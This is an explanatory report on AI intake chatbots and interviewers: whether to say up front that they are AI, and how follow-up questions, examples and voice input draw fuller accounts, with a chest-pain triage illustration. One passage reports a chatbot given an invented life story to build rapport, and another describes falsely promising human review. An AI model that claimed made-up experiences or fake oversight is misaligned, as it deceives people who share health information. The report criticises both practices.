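The tests used only single questions in English, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. Newer models may be more truthful. Still, a provider should test its own chatbot with its own instructions, in both short and long conversations. It also needs a notice that tells people they are talking to an AI and doesn't depend on the model, because many people will never think to ask.

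### Can wording and timing protect detail?

Luo and colleagues found that giving the notice later in the call reduced the damage to sales. In the EU, a health service that similarly collected symptoms before mentioning the AI would break the rule about the first interaction. Delaying the notice would also preserve detail only by letting people believe they are talking to a person, so the objections to hiding the AI apply to it as well.

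A short notice at the start is better than a long explanation of how the system works. On an emergency line, "This is an AI. What's the address?" takes about three seconds. A long explanation would delay help, and callers might hang up before the first question. The Commission also considers technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient by themselves, because they don't explain what the system means for the user.

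The notice can also address the reasons people might tell an AI less. If people worry that the AI will treat them as a standard case, a service could say, "I'm an AI. I'll use what you write to judge how soon you need care, so please include anything unusual." This asks for details that people might otherwise think are pointless to mention. The wording hasn't been tested, but the persuasion experiment gives a reason to try it. People in that experiment responded differently when they were told what the chatbot was trying to do, but not when they were told it was an AI.

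If a nurse will read the report, the notice could say that too. This might make people write more, as it did in Gnewuch and colleagues' field experiment, but it could also make them less candid. It may therefore suit a service for headaches better than one for sexual health. A service shouldn't leave the nurse out of the notice to encourage candour, because patients have as much right to know about a human reader as about an AI. It could reduce patients' worry by saying who will not see their answers, such as an employer or a relative, if that is true.

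People should be told when the listener changes, for example when a human dispatcher takes over a call from the AI. For voice systems, the Commission recommends reminders after interruptions or when the AI's role changes during a call.

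## How can an AI draw out a fuller account?

The best-supported way for an AI to get a fuller account is to ask for the missing fact. A single follow-up question makes people's answers more specific, and in one experiment an AI interviewer collected more text in half an hour than human interviewers did. Showing an example, explaining why a fact matters and letting people answer by voice are sensible and take little effort, but there is less evidence for them. The main obstacle is that language models often answer instead of asking, even when they could detect that something is missing.

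### Asking for the missing fact

When an AI asks a follow-up question, the person doesn't have to decide what is relevant and only has to answer. In a simple example from *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), a student complained that some courses were outdated, a language model asked which ones, and the student named the courses on AI and natural language processing.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, compared follow-up questions from a chatbot with an ordinary online survey. They asked 1,800 American adults about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. In one of the three groups, the chatbot could ask once after each answer for more detail or a more relevant reply. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from found that the follow-ups made opinions substantially more specific and more likely to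 include reasons.

The average chat took six minutes instead of three, partly because people had to wait for the chatbot. The first follow-up question also raised the dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. Later follow-ups did not, perhaps because people got used to them or because those who disliked them had already left.

The chatbot asked for more after at least 96% of answers, so it rarely judged an answer good enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking people to elaborate, but weaker evidence that an AI can pick out the one fact that matters.

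In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or a human about times they had needed help with their studies. The students knew which one was interviewing them. Both kinds of interviewer worked from the same list of main questions and wrote their own follow-ups.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
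|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Time to produce the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI got 65% more text than the human interviewers because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. Individual answers to the AI were a quarter shorter, though that could be chance. The difference in specificity could also be chance, but with so few students, answers to the human interviewers could really have been more specific by as much as 0.7 points.

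More text may not mean more facts, either. Seven of the AI's 20 interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions, and Guven and colleagues suggest that the later questions may have felt repetitive. That could be why only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. They may also have skipped them because refusing to answer a machine feels less rude. Someone in distress might welcome being able to skip a question without feeling rude, as long as the AI doesn't record the skipped question as a "no".

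The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was a small model, far weaker than today's best systems. A skilled interviewer and a current model might both do better.

People can also misunderstand the question. In an experiment by Conrad and colleagues, an animated interviewer asked 73 people 12 questions about housing, work and purchases. Participants answered on behalf of fictional people, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Their answers were more accurate when the interviewer, with help from a hidden person, could explain what its questions meant. An AI that asks whether a headache was "sudden" should therefore be able to explain what counts as sudden.

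### Do fuller accounts lead to better decisions?

The largest experiment on AI interviewers took place in hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied spoken interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two.

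Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers than the same number interviewed by humans, probably in part because the AI's interviews were more consistent and collected more information relevant to hiring. Human recruiters made every decision, and the people they hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But job applicants have a strong incentive to answer fully, and the questions are seldom as painful as those about suicide or abuse.

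*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) compared AI interviews with written applications. In two experiments, candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview at rates 17.5 and 20 percentage points higher than candidates shortlisted from their CVs alone, though both estimates are imprecise.

However, 75% of the candidates invited to the AI interview never completed it. This may not matter much to an employer, because Aka and Palikot found that completion had more to do with motivation than with likely performance. It matters more to a health service, because some people may feel too ill to finish a long interview.

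### How patients received a chatbot's questions

Li, Gross and colleagues, in *Beyond the Waiting Room*, tested an intake chatbot with 33 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto in 2023. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history before the patient saw a doctor. All the patients were told it was automated, but only 16 were writing to GPT-4. The other 17 were writing to one of two medical professionals, who had the same 15 questions and the same instructions.

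One instruction was to follow up on vague answers. By one of the researchers' counts, the professionals asked an average of 3.0 follow-up questions per patient and GPT-4 asked 0.4. By another, the averages were 3.4 and 1.3. One patient told GPT-4 that her mother had several allergies and was surprised that it didn't ask which ones.

Patients who wrote to the professionals sent about three more messages each, but only about ten more words in total, and the difference in words could be due to chance. So the extra questions did not clearly produce longer accounts. They may still have produced better ones, since even a one-word answer such as "penicillin" can add useful information, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

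Two patients gave incomplete answers when GPT-4 asked about several things at once. It asked one patient, in a single message, whether he had anything else to say about his symptoms and whether he had any chronic conditions. He couldn't immediately think of anything to add about his symptoms, and the conversation moved on. The other patient had three symptoms but gave a single severity score when GPT-4 asked about all three together, so nobody could tell which symptom it described. One of the professionals asked a similar patient about one symptom at a time.

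GPT-4's sympathy also annoyed some patients. The chatbot thanked patients about eight times per conversation, and one said that "I'm sorry to hear that" seemed "very fake" from a chatbot. The same patient was puzzled to be thanked for honesty after answering a question about alcohol, as if the chatbot had suspected a lie. Li and colleagues recommend saving thanks for when someone seems to have shared something difficult.

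Some patients found the questions excessive. One had come about a simple problem and didn't see why the chatbot asked about past surgery. The chatbot also asked everyone about drug use and about mental illness in the family. If an AI only has to decide how soon someone with a twisted ankle needs care, those answers don't help, and collecting them creates a sensitive record for no benefit. A good test for any question is whether some possible answer would change what happens next.

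### Do models ask before they answer?

Models can often identify an incomplete question but answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, more than half of which had several possible meanings, such as "Who was the president?" When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases.

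The models also asked fewer questions when they had relevant documents to read. This could be a problem for health chatbots that look up medical guidance before replying, because a model with plenty of material on headaches might be less likely to ask about the user's own headache. But the finding may not apply to today's health chatbots, because the models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are old, and a wrong guess about a president does little harm.

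*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems where several facts were missing. One example is a guessing game in which the model knows that an animal can swim and must be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. If the model asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, it can stop, because only the shark has them. If the answer is no, it has to keep asking, and identifying the penguin takes three facts in all: it has no gills, lays eggs and has feathers.

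The number of questions an AI needs therefore depends on the answers it gets, so it can't settle on a number in advance. In logic problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated how many questions they would need about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped before they had enough information.

The order of the questions also mattered. Some of the problems came from medical decision trees, in which one finding determines which question is relevant next. When models asked in the wrong order, their final answers were less accurate, even if they eventually had all the facts. Still, models that began with a poor question but kept looking for relevant facts usually found enough of them. Real people may lose patience after a poor first question, unlike the program that answered the models.

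A chatbot could look competent on a medical test without asking any questions. Huang and colleagues found that a mid-sized model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right on an existing test from the incomplete opening description alone. Such a chatbot could still fail patients who at first leave out a fact that would change the diagnosis.

An AI must also make good use of the reply. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used signals inside models to detect when they had too little information, and made them ask a question at those points. This worked nearly as well as a perfect detector, but it did not reliably improve on the models' performance without the intervention. Most of the remaining problem was in how the models used the clarification.

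One solution is to have a separate program, rather than the language model, decide what to ask. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), this program uses structured medical knowledge to work out what is missing, and the language model only handles the wording. When patients had left out relevant facts, obtaining those facts helped far more than improving the wording of the query. Asking the model again did not guard against errors, because several versions gave the same wrong diagnosis every time.

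A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 shows how well an AI can do when it asks good questions and gets answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

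These results don't show what real patients would tell the system. A simulated case supplies the facts on request, while a patient may have forgotten when the pain began or be ashamed of what caused it. The system could also order tests, which a chatbot talking to someone at home can't do. The study is therefore better evidence about choosing questions and reasoning from the answers than about getting people to answer.

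### Three questions about chest pain

Suppose someone writes "Chest pain since this morning" without saying whether the pain is still there, what it feels like or what brought it on. The table gives three questions to ask, starting with the one whose answer could change the advice most. The table is only an illustration, and clinicians would need to set the rules for a real service.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
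|---|---|---|
| Do you have the pain now? | Call an ambulance and stop asking | Ask the next question |
| Did it feel tight or heavy, spread to your arm, back, neck or jaw, or make you breathless, sweaty or faint? | Get emergency care now, even though the pain has gone | Ask the next question |
| Did it come on with effort and ease when you rested? | See a doctor today | See a doctor soon, and call an ambulance if the pain returns |

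Pain that has lasted for hours could be a heart attack, and further questions in a chat can't rule that out. The AI should therefore accept some false alarms from people who still have the pain but turn out to have heartburn.

The AI's first message shouldn't make anyone wait for help. It can write, "Do you have the pain now? If so, call an ambulance before you reply." Someone too ill to reply then still has the most important advice. If no reply comes, the AI should treat the answer as unknown and repeat the advice.

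The second question can safely cover several signs at once, despite the rule against combining questions, because a yes to any of them leads to the same advice. The severity question at the Toronto clinic was different because each symptom needed its own score.

The third question matters because pain that comes with effort and goes with rest can mean the heart isn't getting enough blood. If the AI asked the questions in reverse order and each answer took 30 seconds, someone still in pain would wait an extra minute before hearing that they need an ambulance.

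The AI can leave questions about family history, medication and smoking to the doctor. The answers could all help the doctor find the cause, but none of them would make it safe to ignore pain that is still there.

### Questions that suggest the answer

A direct question can bring out a missing fact, but it can also get a false answer. In another group of their experiment, Barari and colleagues had the chatbot sort each answer into a category and ask the person whether the category was right. When participants gave reasons for their view of the economy, they accepted 96.2% of the chatbot's categories, but independent coders agreed with only 66.7%. For news sources, the figures were 93.0% and 60.9%.

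Participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it was the right choice for 10 to 40% of answers. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, since participants knew best what they meant, but the most likely explanation is that many people accepted a description that was only roughly right because that was easier than correcting it.

If an AI asks "So the pain spread to your left arm?", the person may say yes even if it didn't. They may then repeat the detail to a doctor, and perhaps come to remember it as true. "Where did you feel the pain?" doesn't suggest an answer, but it may not bring out a fact that the person thinks is irrelevant.

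A reasonable compromise is for the AI to begin with an open question and then ask directly about any missing fact that its answer depends on. Offering alternatives also helps, as in "Did it come on suddenly or build up slowly?"

How strongly a question may suggest an answer depends on the harm a false yes could do. A false yes about chest pain usually leads to an unnecessary check-up. A false yes from a child who may have been abused could lead to an accusation against an innocent person, or give others a reason to doubt a true report. An AI talking to a child should ask questions such as "What happened then?" and avoid naming an act or a person the child hasn't mentioned. Once it knows whether the child is safe, it should leave the details to a trained interviewer.

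Patients at the Toronto clinic wanted to see what the chatbot would tell the doctor, in case either side had misunderstood. But if people tend to say yes, asking "Is this correct?" after a summary will leave many mistakes uncorrected. A summary that includes a line such as "When it started: not mentioned" gives the person something specific to correct.

### Showing an example and saying why a fact matters

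An example of a good account can help before the AI asks anything. Instead of an empty box, the person might see: "My left ear has hurt since Tuesday. It got worse last night, I have a fever of 38.5 and I can't hear well on that side." This shows that times, changes and other symptoms are useful, and that the service can process full sentences.

Neither Barari and colleagues nor Guven and colleagues tested examples, so the case for using examples rests mainly on reasoning. The navigation experiment in *Mind the Style* weakly suggests they could work. People used more numbers with a chatbot that used more numbers (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the chatbot may have used more numbers because the people did.

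People may copy an example's content as well as its form. Someone with a headache who reads about a "sudden, worst-ever headache" may borrow the phrase. An example about a different problem, such as an earache, mostly avoids this. The example should also be short. An emergency service shouldn't show one, because callers need to give their location immediately.

An AI can also explain why a fact matters, since people leave out what they think is irrelevant. Several patients in Li and colleagues' study held back parts of their medical history for this reason. GPT-4 explained its questions about six times per conversation, compared with four for the medical professionals. The researchers think this may have led some patients to say more, though they didn't test the effect separately.

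Other patients simplified what they wrote because they doubted that a chatbot would understand it. One explained, "I was trying to keep it short and not too detailed". This patient was actually writing to a medical professional, so their belief about chatbots was enough to make them hold back. A sentence such as "You can write to me as you would to a nurse" might have corrected that belief.

Giving a reason for every question would add reading and make a 15-question interview tedious, so it makes sense to keep reasons for questions that seem odd or intrusive, such as "Have you taken any drugs today? Some can cause chest pain, and the treatment is different." The reason must also be true, because a made-up medical purpose would trick people into giving up private information.

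### Typing or speaking?

People usually say more than they type. Guven and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of typed and spoken survey answers to explain why the answers in their interviews were so short, but they note that written answers also tend to be more considered. A spoken account of a headache may be longer without containing more useful facts, because speakers repeat themselves and wander off the subject.

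Voice is useful for people who type slowly, read poorly or are in too much pain to use a keyboard. It can also work for long interviews. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI that conducted a 123-question phone survey lasting about half an hour. Of the people who completed it, 86% described the experience as neutral or positive, but that figure excludes those who hung up. People given a shorter survey seemed more comfortable with the AI, though only 24 answered the questions about this.

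AI interviewers had practical drawbacks in Jabarian and Henkel's job interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, applicants found the AI less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice preferred the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. A 7% fault rate would be much more serious on an emergency line, where callers would need a way to reach a person immediately.

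Some people prefer to type. Patients at the Toronto clinic liked having time to think, and one said that knowing someone was waiting for an answer made them hurry. Others in the room can also overhear speech, which could endanger someone with a violent partner.

Typing can make people less candid because it can feel like leaving a permanent record, as one patient pointed out. Speech may feel less permanent even when every word is recorded, so the service should tell people about the recording before they start. It is probably best to offer both and let people switch, for example by describing the pain aloud and typing the part about drugs.

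### Should the AI be friendly or talk about itself?

A friendlier tone seems to make conversations more pleasant without changing much about how people write. In *Mind the Style*, 312 people asked a chatbot called NAVI for directions to an embassy on a map. One version of NAVI was warm and encouraging, and the other was brief and businesslike. Another 158 people followed written instructions with no chatbot.

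Users of the friendly version rated their satisfaction about six points higher, on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those using the direct version. But the two groups sent messages of about the same number and length, and neither group's overall style moved closer to its chatbot's. Written instructions worked better than either chatbot, so conversation isn't always the best way to help someone with a simple task.

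The task limits what can be concluded about tone, because people needed directions and had nothing personal to tell. A friendly manner might matter more when someone is frightened or ashamed. For ordinary details, though, asking a question will probably draw out more than changing the chatbot's tone.

An AI can also reveal something about itself, since people tend to share personal things with those who do the same. Conrad and colleagues cite a study in which a more talkative interviewing program led students to use more words and reveal more personal information about love and relationships. Kleinert and colleagues also found, tentatively, that people revealed slightly more about themselves after reading more personal replies.

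*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme form of this with 170 people who had worries about work. One chatbot said nothing about itself, another made general remarks such as "I've felt that too", and a third had an invented life story that matched the user's problem. It might tell a student worried about getting a research job that it was a graduate who had once struggled to find one. People felt most rapport with the third chatbot and least with the first. The questionnaires did not measure whether people gave a fuller account.

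A service that collects safety-critical accounts shouldn't copy this method, because the chatbot never had the experience it claims to share. A chatbot that describes its first job also undermines the identity notice by encouraging people to forget that it is an AI. It can safely disclose its real limits, which give it an honest reason to ask for facts. For example, it could say, "I can't see you or hear how you're breathing, so please tell me if you feel short of breath."

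Drawing people out may also affect the AI. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models with simulated users who revealed more or less about themselves before sending the same kind of message. These earlier disclosures changed how models accepted or challenged the users' view of the situation, and the effect often lasted for several turns after the conversation had returned to lighter subjects. Developers should check that when a man confides his fears and then says his chest pain is "just stress", their AI still asks him the questions anyone else would need.

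### Saying that a person will read it

Truthfully telling people that a human is involved can lengthen their messages, as it did by 23% in Gnewuch and colleagues' field experiment. But it doesn't always encourage detail. One patient in Li and colleagues' study kept his answers "brief and high-level" because the doctor, not the chatbot, would make the diagnosis. He apparently expected to give the doctor the details later.

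A notice that a person will read the account should also say what they will use it for. Patients who are told "A nurse will read this and decide how soon you need to be seen" have a reason to include everything now, whereas "You'll see a doctor afterwards" gives them a reason to wait.

The notice should also say when someone will read the message and how to reach a person sooner.

People value human review, so falsely claiming it is tempting. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the employer if a human manager had reviewed the decision. The same article argues for real review rather than a token approval button. A health service that falsely promised a call from a nurse would be worse than an employer with such a button, because a patient might stay at home waiting for it.

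A true notice has costs as well, in staff time and possibly in candour.

### Trying it on real people

Developers often test chatbots on users played by another language model, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. But simulated users write differently from people, and most of the differences make the chatbot's job easier. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* compared the two on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a present. The simulated users were almost always polite, and they wrote formally in 78% of conversations, compared with 50% for real people.

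Simulated users also wrote nearly five times as much per message as real people, about 178 tokens (words or parts of words) against 37. Such long messages leave the chatbot little to ask about, so a chatbot that never asks questions could pass a test with simulated users and then fail with a real person who types "bad headache". Simulated users promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 96% of conversations, while real people did so in 14%.

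A simulated user is still useful for checking whether an AI asks about a weapon or combines two questions in one message. It can't show whether a frightened person would answer, or how many questions someone in pain would put up with. To test that, a service could randomly assign real users to different versions of its chatbot while staff watch for emergencies. A clinician could interview the users soon afterwards to learn what they left out.

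Such a test should also follow up the people who stopped halfway. If Aka and Palikot had looked only at completed interviews, they would have missed three quarters of the people invited.
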